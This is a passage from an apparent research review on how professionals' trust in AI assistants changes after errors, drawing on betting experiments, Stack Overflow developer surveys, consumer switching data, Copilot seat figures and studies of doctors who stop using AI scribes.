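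Their test of this idea was designed to detect overuse of the AI. In the main sample, 117 people assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and saw each result. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose whether a person or the AI would handle ten easy problems and ten hard ones. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would yield 14.4 correct answers on average. Giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2 and giving everything to people only 10.1, so abandoning the AI would lose far more correct answers than overusing it.

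When the AI had a name and a human-like logo, 34% of participants gave it all the problems and 55% chose the best split. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 15% gave it all the problems and 73% chose the best split. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box presentation also reduced overuse but did not make the best split more common. The researchers suspect that those participants misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems by school level for the second sample.

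*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found the same belief in a general ability. Participants expected an AI's different skills to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

### Confident errors and slow recovery

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines errors that an AI makes confidently, which give users less warning than errors it sounds unsure about. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the result. The AI was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. The questions had fictional premises so that nobody could look up the answers.

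One group saw only normal answers. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal ones. The first group bet an average of 7 cents and judged 89% of the answers correctly, compared with 5 cents and 78% for the second. Correct answers with low confidence scores also reduced bets, but by less.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. After one, bets fell by about half a cent, which could have been chance. After five, bets fell by 1.4 cents, and the drop lasted. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five confident errors had recovered to judging 90% of the answers correctly, close to the control group's 92%, but they still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with the control group's 6.8. At 90% accuracy, each cent bet returns an average profit of 0.8 cents, so their caution cost them money.

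In the simulated dairy, by contrast, trust mostly returned within a few trials of a brief fault. One possible reason is that operators could still see whether the pump was working. But after the confident errors, participants could rely less on the signal they had used to tell good answers from bad ones.

Mistrust also spread from one type of question to another. In another version, the AI answered both trivia and mathematics questions but made confident errors on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Operators in the dairy, by contrast, had not extended their distrust of one controller to others that worked independently. People presumably saw both sets of answers as the work of a single system, which is also how the lawyer sees an assistant that writes her letters and summarizes her contracts.

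Less is known about how the timing of an error changes its effect. Guo and Yang's rule predicts that an early failure lowers trust more than a late one. In 2006, Sanchez observed in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that researchers had almost completely ignored how errors are distributed over time. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-diagnosis aid before it first failed. They found that failures affected both trust and complacency about checking more than correct recommendations did. The Dalhousie experiment, in which trust kept falling as the aid improved, also suggests that trust is hard to recover after a bad start.

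Dhuliawala and colleagues put all five errors in a row after only ten normal answers, and sessions averaged less than seven minutes. They note that longer gaps between uses might soften people's reactions. Their results therefore don't show whether a professional's trust would recover over months, or how she would react to the same five errors after the assistant had worked well for a year.

### When a strong reaction is justified

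Some researchers dispute that people are averse to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and points to the widespread use of services such as Google Search, Netflix and the automated financial adviser Betterment. The popularity of Netflix is weak evidence about professional work, since a bad film recommendation does little harm and few people have a human alternative.

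Their finding is also easier to reconcile with algorithm aversion than the two names suggest, because people may well favour algorithms until they see them fail. Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no forecasts, were more confident in the model than in the human. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants expected ChatGPT to beat a random person at every level of difficulty. If people do start out favouring algorithms, part of the later fall in trust corrects an inflated first impression, as most of the estimates in the table did. The aversion also had limits. In the larger airline study, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. Within this group, 63% of those who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

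A surprising error can also be good evidence that a system is unreliable. In the betting game, the AI's normal wrong answers never had confidence scores above 55%. Its normal behaviour could not produce a wrong answer with a score of 90%, so participants who saw one had good reason to conclude that the AI could fail in a way they had not yet seen. By the end they had gone 45 questions without another such error, which rules out a rate of such errors above about 6%, assuming the system had stopped changing. Some caution was still reasonable, though probably less than they showed.

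Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. Most users know little about how an AI works, so their knowledge of people gives them a starting point. Someone who judged each task separately would avoid false inferences but would learn more slowly, and might take longer to adopt a useful tool. For some tasks, how hard people find them may be a fair guide to how hard an AI will find them. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites research showing that people can often predict when and how an AI will misclassify an image, although some of its mistakes puzzle them.

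A strong reaction can also be justified when errors have serious consequences. Suppose the lawyer has been sending out summaries unchecked. With the times from the break-even calculation and 300 minutes wasted by each error, this is worthwhile as long as more than 83% of the summaries are usable. If each error wastes 3,000 minutes, the threshold rises to just over 98%. In that case, a lawyer who lowers her estimate of the usable share from 99% to 97% after one bad summary should stop sending them out unchecked, even though her trust has barely changed.

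But the harm an error could do affects how reliable an assistant needs to be, not how reliable it is. A lawyer has no grounds to say that half the summaries are wrong just because one wrong summary could ruin her client. The people who bet too little on the AI in the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues also can't point to high losses, because they could win as much from a correct bet as they could lose from a wrong one.

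## The view that professionals lose faith but keep using the tools

The lawyer stopped giving contracts to her AI assistant once she distrusted its summaries. Either accurate learning or overcorrection could explain that, because on both views people who lose trust in a tool use it less. On a third view, most professionals in her position would complain about the summaries but keep asking for them, so trust could fall a long way while hardly anyone stopped using the tool.

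### The Stack Overflow surveys

The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. The figures below are from its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), its retrospective *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), and its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

| Year | Favourable view of AI tools | Currently use AI tools |
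|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77% | 44% |
| 2024 | 72% | 62% |
| 2025 | 60% | 79% |
| 2026 | 62% | Question changed |

The 2026 question also covered AI agents and asked respondents to tick the kinds of tool they used at work, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The answers therefore aren't comparable with earlier ones, but use has clearly not collapsed. Stack Overflow reports that 80% of respondents in 2026 used AI for at least an hour a day.

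Opinion has also become more divided. Between 2024 and 2026, very favourable views rose from 24% to 32% and unfavourable ones from 6% to 22%. Part of this may come from the rewording of "favorable" as "somewhat favorable".

In a separate question, Stack Overflow asked people how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output. In 2024, 43% trusted it and about 31% distrusted it. Distrust rose to 46% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

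Two figures circulate for the share of developers who trusted AI output in 2025, 33% and 29%, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both. The 29% comes from a Stack Overflow blog post, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which describes a fall from 40%. That 40% includes only developers who "somewhat" trusted AI output in 2024 and omits the 3% who trusted it highly. The 29% most likely omits the same group, which was again about 3%, and rounding would account for the remaining point. Trust therefore fell by about 10 points, from 43% to 33%. Comparing 43% with 29% would overstate the fall as 14 points.

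In 2026 Stack Overflow replaced the scale with a list of statements, and 14,304 people chose one.

| When the respondent trusts AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When it is easy to verify | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI | 1% |

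Stack Overflow added up the first four rows, reported that 87% had some level of trust, and called this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is unsafe because the old scale ran from high trust to high distrust with a neutral point in the middle, while the new list has four ways to express trust and one to express distrust. A programmer who somewhat distrusted AI output in 2025 could have chosen the first row in 2026 without changing her mind. Counting only people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, which would look like a further fall from 33%. The 31% is also puzzling because it matches neither figure for trust in 2025, though it does match the share who *distrusted* AI output in 2024.

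### Who was asked

The fall between 2024 and 2025 may be partly a selection effect. In 2024, about 37,600 people said they used AI tools and 37,302 answered the question about trust, so Stack Overflow seems to have asked only current users that question. It seems to have asked both current users and people who planned to use the tools whether they viewed them favourably. Its announcements of the 2025 results don't say whether it kept these limits.

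Suppose the 2025 survey asked everyone about trust, including the about 21.5% of respondents who did not use AI tools. If all of these non-users said they distrusted the output, users made up the other 24.5 points of the 46% who distrusted it. In that case, 31% of users would have distrusted the output, the same as the year before, and 42% would have trusted it, compared with 43% in 2024. This is an extreme case, since some non-users were surely neutral. Still, a change in who answered could in principle have produced the whole drop without any user losing trust.

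*Getting ready for 2026 results* gives another reason for caution, saying that a new neutral option in 2025 drew answers away from the others. But the 2024 results already include a neutral option, which 27% of respondents chose.

The smaller fall in favourable views from 2023 to 2024 is harder to attribute to newcomers. The share using AI tools or planning to rose only from 70% to 76%. If Stack Overflow asked that group for its views in both years, newcomers could explain the five-point fall only if about one in seven of them had a favourable view. Erin Yepis, who analyses the survey, had a simpler hypothesis, that more people had tried the tools and been disappointed (VentureBeat, *Stack Overflow survey reveals growing gen AI usage among developers*).

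### Distrust among people who stay

The size of the fall in trust is uncertain, but many people clearly use tools they distrust. At least 24.5% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey did both, while 21.5% did not use AI tools at all. The non-users include people who had never tried AI, so distrustful users in the survey outnumbered people who had given up on it. This is the best statistical support for the third view.

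Other surveys show a similar minimum share of people who both use AI and distrust it. The 2025 developer survey for Solidity, a language for writing blockchain programs, had 1,095 respondents. Of these, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output, so at least 33% did both.

Scientists show a similar pattern. *The More Scientists Work With AI, the Less They Trust It*, by Wilkins, reports findings from the academic publisher Wiley that the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025. Over the same period, the share worried about hallucinations, which are fabrications that a model presents as fact, rose from 51% to 64%. At least 26% of the researchers in 2025 therefore both used AI and worried about hallucinations. In 2024, researchers thought AI already surpassed people in more than half of its possible uses, but in 2025 they thought so for less than a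 third. These numbers come from a preview of Wiley's report. Worry is also not quite the same as distrust, because a researcher who has learned to look for invented references may worry more about them and still expect most answers to be right.

People also keep using assistants after the kind of error that made the lawyer stop. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about software development with AI. All but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 78.5% had done so more than once or twice. Yet 65% of those who paid for AI thought it was worth the money. The survey was not designed to find people who had stopped using AI, so it can't show how many others quit because of such bugs.

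### Why people use what they distrust

A poor assistant can still be worth using if its output is quick to check. By the lawyer's break-even calculation, an assistant whose output takes her five minutes to check saves time on an hour-long task if more than a quarter of that output is usable. She could say in a survey that she expects most of its answers to be wrong and still be right to use it every day. Finding a clause in a long contract might be such a task, since she can check the answer by opening the page.

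Programmers have an unusually easy way to check an assistant's work, which is to run the code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 73% did this, while only 25% read every line before running it. Nearly all of them had found that a program can run and still be wrong. The most common complaint in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, from 66% of respondents, was about solutions that are almost right. Such errors take longer to find, so they reduce the time savings that made the tool worth using despite its faults.

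People may also trust an assistant for some tasks and not for others, which Lee and See would describe as trust with high functional specificity. A survey that asks about AI in general doesn't capture this. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those developing with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair systems that customers depend on. In 2025, 72% said that generating whole applications from prompts was not part of their professional work. A programmer who uses AI all day for familiar code but never on live systems might reasonably say that she does not trust it.

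Others may have little choice. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that workers feel this pressure even where AI slows them down, and that they lie about how much it has helped. Ijaz, in *Stack Overflow Survey Reveals Developers Still Use AI Tools Despite Frustrations*, lists both pressure from managers and practical benefits as reasons programmers keep using the tools. These press reports can't show how common forced use is. Stack Overflow's 2024 survey suggests that doubts were more common among staff than among their managers. In that survey, 66% said distrust of the output made it hard for their team to use AI tools, while only 12% named a lack of support from executives.

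Pressure to use an assistant can make usage figures misleading. Parasuraman and Riley defined use as voluntary, but much of what companies now count as use may not be voluntary. If the lawyer's firm tracked how often each employee opened the assistant, she could request a summary of every contract, ignore it and read the contract herself. The log would show heavy use even though she didn't rely on the summaries. If she also told her manager that they saved her hours, a survey of the firm would be wrong as well.

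Competition can have the same effect without any instruction from management. Baltes and colleagues note that programmers are rewarded for output, such as the number of tasks they close, while the harm from a defect comes later and often falls on someone else. The programmer who wrote the code may have left the company by then. A programmer who distrusts AI code but sees colleagues close twice as many tasks with it has a good reason to use it too, even if this puts the company at risk, because her own risk is low.

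Reviewers have even less choice, because they have to deal with AI output as long as their colleagues keep submitting it, however little they trust it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed people who review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague checks before accepting. Of 239 respondents, 65% said they initially trusted AI-written requests less than human ones, and 11% trusted them more. The gap was almost as large among people who had reviewed many AI-written requests as among those who had reviewed few.

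Finally, people may trust the checks around the assistant instead of the assistant. Baltes and colleagues call this "trust laundering". A programmer may have little faith in generated code but submit it because she believes the team's tests and reviewers will catch any errors. That is sensible if the tests are good and the reviewers have time. But some of this trust may rest on checks that nobody carries out. Only 27% of the respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* checked AI code with unit tests, which test small parts of a program separately, and 21% had colleagues review it.

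### When researchers measure trust by use

Studies that measure trust by accepted suggestions treat anyone who accepts a suggestion as trusting the assistant. They could not detect people who distrust a tool and use it anyway, so by their measure the third view is false by definition. Baltes and colleagues note that some of these studies had authors from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have a commercial interest in adoption.

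Software engineering papers that mention trust rarely define it. Baltes and colleagues searched 2,670 papers from leading software engineering conferences and journals between 2022 and 2024 and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three defined it, and one used an established model of it. In information systems, a neighbouring field, 20 of the 24 papers they analysed built on such a model.

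In the most widely used definition, from a 1995 paper by Mayer and colleagues, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Many philosophers go further and argue that monitoring someone is incompatible with trusting them. On either account, the most common answer in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, trusting output that is easy to verify, describes a willingness to use the tool under supervision and hardly counts as trust. The answer also doesn't show how often these people expect the output to be right.

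Acceptance rates can still be useful to researchers and users. Baltes and colleagues cite an argument that these rates can stand in for trust when researchers compare two ways of presenting the same suggestions, because time pressure and the type of task are then much the same for both groups. In one study, programmers who saw how often they had accepted an assistant's suggestions formed more realistic expectations of it.

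Questionnaires have the opposite weakness. Respondents report their attitude directly, but answering doesn't make them vulnerable to the assistant. Two programmers who both expect an assistant to be right 80% of the time may also answer differently, because 80% is good enough for one's prototypes but far too low for the other's payment software. A rise in reported distrust could therefore mean that people now give AI more important work, while their opinion of its accuracy hasn't changed.

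### The people surveys miss

Respondents to Stack Overflow's surveys choose to take part. The *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) recruited them mainly through the company's own website, blog, emails and social media, so frequent visitors were more likely to see the invitation. AI has changed who visits. In 2025, about 35% said some of their visits resulted from problems with AI, and in 2026, 64% said they visited less often for simple questions. Programmers who are happy with their assistant have less reason to visit and are therefore less likely to see the survey, which probably makes distrust look more common than it is. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it promotes itself as a source of answers checked by people.

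The mix of countries in a survey also affects the level of trust it measures. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. A survey with a smaller share of Indian respondents than the year before would show lower trust even if nobody's opinion had changed.

Some evidence also suggests that people who use AI more view it more favourably. In a 2026 survey, 71% of people who used AI daily had a favourable view of it, compared with 62% of all respondents. People who like a tool may use it more, heavy users may learn what it does well, or those who dislike it may already have cut back. One survey can't show which of these explanations is right.

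The most serious problem for the third view is that people who stop using AI drop out of the data. The 2024 question about trust seems to have gone only to current users, and in 2026 only 74 of the 14,304 people who answered said they were unsure or did not use AI. Consider again a firm where 40 of 100 users distrust the assistant. Over the next year, 20 of the 40 stop using it, 20 of the other users lose trust but stay, and 40 colleagues start using it, half of whom soon distrust it. The firm now has 120 users, 60 of whom distrust the assistant. A survey of users would show use up by a fifth and distrust up from 40% to 50%, and a manager could easily conclude that distrust doesn't make people leave, even though half of the original doubters have left.

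## How many people stop using AI assistants, and why

The three views disagree first about whether people who lose trust in an assistant use it less or stop using it, and surveys of current users can't show which. The number who stop depends heavily on what they have to give up to be counted. In any three-month period, few people cut back on AI as a whole, but in some health systems more than a third of the doctors who had tried an AI note-taking tool were later not using it.

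### Switching and cancelling

Recon Analytics, a US market research firm, surveys American adults every week about the AI tools they choose for themselves, for personal use or work. Between June and September 2026, 18% of the 31,569 AI users it asked said they had changed their main AI tool in the previous three months. About two thirds of them answered a follow-up about the other tools they used, and about 90% of those who did still used their old main tool as their second or third choice.

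If the switchers who skipped the follow-up question about other tools were like those who answered, about 2% of AI users gave up their former main tool entirely in those three months. But switchers who used no other tools might well have skipped the question. If everyone who skipped it had dropped their old tool, the share would be about 7%.

People who use AI most often are also the most likely to switch tools. Among those who used it several times a day, 9% switched in an average month, compared with 3% of those who used it a few times a month. People responsible for their firm's or department's choice of AI switched about twice as often as everyone else. The most common main reason for switching was better answers, closely followed by wanting to try something new. A product that loses many users isn't necessarily failing. Over the quarter, Claude lost 31% of the people who had used it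 as their main tool, about twice ChatGPT's 15%. But it gained 1.7 such users for each one it lost, the best ratio of any tool in the survey.

Recon also found that 12% of people who currently paid for an AI tool had cancelled an AI subscription in the previous three months. Everyone in this group was still paying for at least one tool, so the figure is not quite a churn rate. Among the 3,131 people who had ever paid, 17% (about 530) had cancelled. If that group included the 1,449 current payers, about 170 of the people who cancelled were still paying for an AI tool and about 360 were not. Those 360 may have kept using free versions, as most AI users do.

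Of 3,166 people surveyed in August 2026, 3.0% said their use of AI had fallen over the past three months, while 47.5% said it had risen. The share reporting a fall had been almost the same over the previous six months. If different people cut back each quarter, about 12% would do so in a year, though some would presumably return.

These answers come from a commercial panel and rely on people remembering what they did. Recon doesn't cover contracts between AI companies and employers, so it provides little information about tools that staff have but did not choose. The question about switching went only to people who used AI at least a few times a month, which excluded anyone who had already quit. The question about falling use may have a similar gap, since only about half of that survey's respondents answered it.

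### What people mean when they say they stopped

The same August survey shows how unreliable such answers can be. Nearly a quarter of the 6,255 respondents said that news about AI data centres had made them use AI less or stop, but so did 22% of those who had reported using AI more. Of the 489 who said they had stopped, 43% also said they never used AI. Recon takes this to mean that many of them already didn't use AI and cited the news as a reason. But people who had quit could also say they never use AI, so the answer doesn't distinguish them from people who never started.

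A widely read claim of mass abandonment rests on a similar confusion. In the Fortune article *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that a large and growing share of the workforce had stopped using AI altogether. The article relied on a survey by WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. It found that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand, and another 33% had not used AI at all. Lichtenberg combined the two groups and concluded that roughly eight in ten workers were avoiding or rejecting the technology.

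Neither figure measures how many people stopped using AI. A worker who used an assistant for fifty tasks and did one by hand would count among the 54%. The company lawyer would also count if she still gave the assistant her letters but read the contracts herself, which may be the best way to use it. People who have never used AI can't have stopped, and WalkMe's report describes them as workers nobody has reached, not as people who resist AI. WalkMe sells software meant to get employees to use their company's systems, so it has a commercial interest in reporting failed adoption.

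Gallup's surveys of US employees show that AI use at work is still growing. Between 2023 and early 2026, the share who use it frequently rose from under 10% to over 27%, and the share who use it occasionally rose from roughly 10% to 21%. These totals make mass abandonment unlikely, but people could still be steadily quitting while a larger number start.

### Copilot seats and Copilot users

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office software, looks successful when measured by paid seats but unsuccessful when measured by users. By January 2026, Microsoft had sold 15 million seats at a list price of $30 a month each. Directions on Microsoft (2026) calculates that this was 3.33% of Microsoft's commercial office subscribers. By the end of April there were over 20 million seats, 250% more than a year earlier, according to the newsletter Workforce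 Training Executive Intelligence. Seat numbers alone suggest that Copilot has no problem with people leaving.

But employers buy the Copilot seats, so an employee who stops using it doesn't cancel anything, and her seat still counts as sold at least until the contract comes up for renewal. In *Microsoft’s AI Efforts Are Faceplanting*, Landymore summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, including a note from Citi analysts that some companies were using only about 10% of the seats they had paid for. An idle seat may belong to someone who gave up on Copilot or to someone who never opened it, so these companies may have had very few employees who stopped.

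Landymore also reports a Recon finding that the share of paying subscribers who preferred Copilot as their main chatbot fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026. The article describes them as Copilot subscribers, but it compares the fall with a rise for Google's Gemini from 12.8% to 15.7%, which makes more sense if the group was everyone who paid for any AI tool. In that case, Copilot's share could have fallen partly because other companies signed up new customers. For that to explain the whole drop, without any Copilot users changing their preference, the total number of paying users would have to grow by 63% in six months. That is a lot, so some Copilot users probably did change their minds.

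Recon Analytics' later data show a smaller loss. Of the 5,751 people who named both the tool they left and the one they chose in the summer of 2026, 496 had left Copilot and 388 had moved to it. Most people who switch keep their old tool, so many of the 496 probably still used Copilot for something. Recon describes Copilot as a product people have "rather than a product people pick". Among consumers, 57% have heard of Copilot, but Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment* finds it has the widest gap of any major brand between people who know of it and people who use it.

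Most of the complaints in Landymore's article are about problems other than wrong answers. Customers found the many versions of Copilot confusing, disliked having it forced on them, and had trouble moving work between their office and home versions. A person could stop using Copilot for any of these reasons while trusting its output as much as before. Pressure can also lead people to use an assistant they don't trust. In Microsoft's own sales organization, the share of staff using Copilot rose from 20% to over 70% in a year, while people familiar with the matter told the Journal that the company was asking employees to quantify their use of such tools.

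### Doctors who tried AI note-taking

Some of the best evidence about professionals comes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note for the doctor to correct and sign. Health systems log each use, so researchers can count inactive users without relying on anyone's memory.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 emergency departments in one US health system, where using an AI scribe was voluntary. About a year after the first clinicians got the scribe, 202 of 414 clinicians were active users and 20 had dropped out. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) counted users at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee 11 weeks after the center gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians. *Real-world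 evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 months in a large hospital network.

The fourth row of the table comes from a survey instead of logs. For *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) asked 598 general practitioners (GPs) whether they used a scribe, had used one in the past or never had.

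| Group | Had ever used a scribe | Still using one | No longer using one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency departments (Kashiouris and colleagues) | 222 | 202 | 9% |
| Vanderbilt (Wright and colleagues) | 1,223 | 1,032 | 16% |
| Spanish hospitals (Alcázar-Peral and colleagues) | 7,147 | 4,397 | 38% |
| UK GPs (Derksen and colleagues) | 376 | 240 | 36% |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Vanderbilt counted anyone who had not used the scribe for 30 days as inactive, and its users included trainees who rotate between departments and academics who rarely see outpatients. The Spanish figure includes anyone who did not use the scribe in December 2025, a holiday month. October, the busiest month, had only 5% more users than December, so the holiday probably explains just part of the gap. Some doctors may also have changed jobs. But for much of 2025, several hundred Spanish doctors a month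 were trying the scribe for the first time, and the newest had had little time to stop using it. The share of early users who had stopped could therefore be higher than 38%.

Many others used the tools only lightly. About half of the Spanish doctors who tried the scribe had used it for more than 100 consultations by the end of the study. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study of more than 1,800 US clinicians with scribes, 32% of whom used them in more than half of their visits. *Baseline AI Economic Literacy and Enacted Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools* followed 96 cancer and critical-care professionals for a year after their hospitals introduced AI tools. Of these, 62 used a tool at least once and 36 met the study's definition of sustained use, so at most 42% of those who tried one stopped using it regularly. Light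 use can mean that a doctor has partly given up on the scribe, or that they have learned which patients it suits.

Satisfaction surveys in these hospitals leave out many of the people who stopped using the scribes. At Vanderbilt, 91% of respondents said they would be disappointed to lose the scribe, but only 209 of the 947 clinicians surveyed replied, and Wright and colleagues warn that enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. In Spain, clinicians' average rating of their experience rose from 4.9 out of 10 in May 2025 to 5.7 in July. Alcázar-Peral and colleagues see this as a sign that the system and its use were maturing, but a change in who was surveyed might by itself have raised the average. The May survey went to everyone with more than 20 scribe-assisted consultations and the July survey only to those with more than 50, so a doctor who gave up in frustration after 30 could answer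 only the first.

The 136 GPs who had stopped using a scribe did so an average of 6.6 months before the survey. Of these, 88 meant to use one again, 40 were unsure and 8 did not intend to. Those 8 were only about 2% of the GPs who had ever used a scribe. The survey probably missed some GPs who had stopped for a while, because any who had already gone back to a scribe would count as current users. Respondents were younger and more often male than GPs in England generally, and men were more likely to have used a scribe.

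### Reasons for stopping

The GPs could give several reasons for stopping.

| Reason | Share of the 136 past users |
|---|---|
| The practice did not support AI scribes | 32% |
| Legal and liability issues | 28% |
| The scribe was no longer available | 18% |
| Concerns about using AI scribes | 15% |
| High cost | 15% |
| Little perceived benefit | 10% |
| An official communication asking GPs to stop | 9% |
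| Negative media reports | 4% |
| Other | 13% |

Many of these GPs did not freely decide to stop. Lack of support from the practice, loss of access and official requests made up about 41% of the reasons given. Under "other", some GPs wrote that a trial had ended or that their practice had paused use, and one had a broken microphone. These departures belong with the projects that organizations drop, even though a usage log would record them as individual doctors stopping. Current users were about twice as likely as past users to have a scribe built into their computer system, which also suggests practical arrangements mattered.

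Legal worries are harder to separate from trust. In June 2025 NHS England, which runs England's public health service, asked GPs not to use AI scribes that failed its standards and reminded them that liability lay with the individual user or the practice. A GP could think a scribe made no more mistakes than before and still stop using it because she had realized she would have to answer for them. In the break-even calculation, she would count more of the loss from each missed error as her own.

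Accuracy seems to rank low among the GPs' reasons, but this may be because the questionnaire had no separate option for errors or editing time. A GP tired of correcting notes would have had to choose "concerns" or "little perceived benefit", or write in a reason. When Wright and colleagues asked Vanderbilt clinicians why they had stopped using the scribe or used it only partly, the clinicians mainly said that its drafts contained errors, ran too long, or took longer to edit than their usual method took. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* reports that some primary care staff in an English pilot also stopped early because of inaccuracies and limited functions. They also found the scribe's templates hard to change, because the supplier had to validate and test each change. Neither study counted how many people stopped for each reason.

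In logs from the US emergency departments, the typical clinician spent about as long editing an AI-drafted note as one of their own. The median difference was 10 seconds, which could easily be chance. Clinicians who found editing slower may have been right about their own patients. These times exclude writing or dictating the first draft, so the scribe may still have saved time overall.

How well a tool fits the work depends partly on what it replaces. Some Vanderbilt clinicians had been writing notes by copying the previous visit's note and updating it, which the scribe did not support. Copying can be so quick that even an accurate draft saves no time, as with the 15-minute job in the break-even calculation. Other clinicians decided that the scribe could not handle patients with many complex problems, or that it missed the nuances of a discussion about consent to treatment. A doctor who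 keeps using it for simple visits has given it up only for certain tasks, and may have no other complaint about it.

Cost mattered to 15% of the GPs, some of whom had chosen their scribe themselves. In the consumer panel, far fewer people switched mainly for lower prices or a more generous free version than for better answers. At Vanderbilt, some patients and clinicians objected to recording the visit because of privacy concerns.

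Lichtenberg says workers are giving up AI because they fear what will happen if it works too well. The article's evidence is mostly remarks by WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, about layoffs and people's pride in their work, and it includes no figures on why workers bypassed the tools. Recon Analytics found that roughly three in ten US workers feared losing their job to AI. This share hardly differed by age, role or income and changed by only three percentage points in a year. A fear so stable and evenly spread can't easily explain why one person stops using AI and a colleague doesn't, although it might make both less willing to persevere with a poor tool.

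Managers often encourage people to use AI, though someone might also stop because managers think less of those who use it. Recon reports that 18% of workers in the professions that have taken up AI fastest say their AI skills have already earned them a raise. Among people who changed their main tool, 9% said an employer or school had required it. A professional who feared for her standing in such a workplace would have more reason to keep using AI, or to say that she did.

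Researchers have also asked people who still use AI whether they plan to stop. In *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers*, Du, Chen and He (2026) surveyed 256 schoolteachers who had used generative AI in their teaching. The teachers rated their agreement with statements such as "I plan to stop using generative AI for teaching tasks" from 1 to 5. Their average intention to reduce or stop use was 3.08, almost exactly neutral, although their average satisfaction was 3.76.

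Du and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which teachers' opinions of AI affected their anxiety and satisfaction, which in turn affected their intention to stop using it. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers were spread. Among equally satisfied teachers, an increase of one standard deviation in anxiety was associated with an average increase of 0.46 in intention to stop. The same increase in satisfaction was associated with a decrease of 0.32. The strongest predictor of anxiety was the belief that AI produces inaccurate information (0.34), followed by not understanding how it reaches its answers (0.25) and worry about privacy (0.21).

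This suggests that errors may drive people away partly by making them nervous about using the tool. That is plausible for teachers, who have to defend what they teach in front of a class. But the teachers answered all the questions at one time, so the survey can't show which came first. Those who had already decided to stop might have described AI as inaccurate to justify it. A high score for intention to stop also did not necessarily mean a plan to leave, because one of the three statements used to measure it said only that the teacher "may" stop, and another was about reducing use. The researchers also didn't check who later stopped. Some teachers may keep using AI despite their anxiety because it saves them an evening's preparation, while others may be satisfied with it but lose access when their school changes its rules.

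## How the same person's trust changes over months

Du and colleagues questioned the Chinese teachers only once, so they could not tell whether the teachers' doubts about accuracy came before their thoughts of stopping. Asking the company lawyer about her assistant in March, June and September would have shown whether her enthusiasm faded and whether it came back. Few studies have followed users of generative AI in this way. Some of them lasted only days or weeks, and more than half of the participants in the largest survey dropped out.

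### Developers asked twice

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 158 professional software engineers who were using AI coding assistants in October 2024. In April 2025, 101 users completed a second questionnaire, and 95 of them were from the original 158.

These 95 engineers used AI about as often as before, and in the full groups, 57% used it daily in October and 61% in April. Both times, 84% said AI had improved their productivity. Of the 95, 77% gave the same productivity rating twice, 14% gave a lower one the second time and 9% a higher one. Nobody went from a neutral or positive rating to a negative one.

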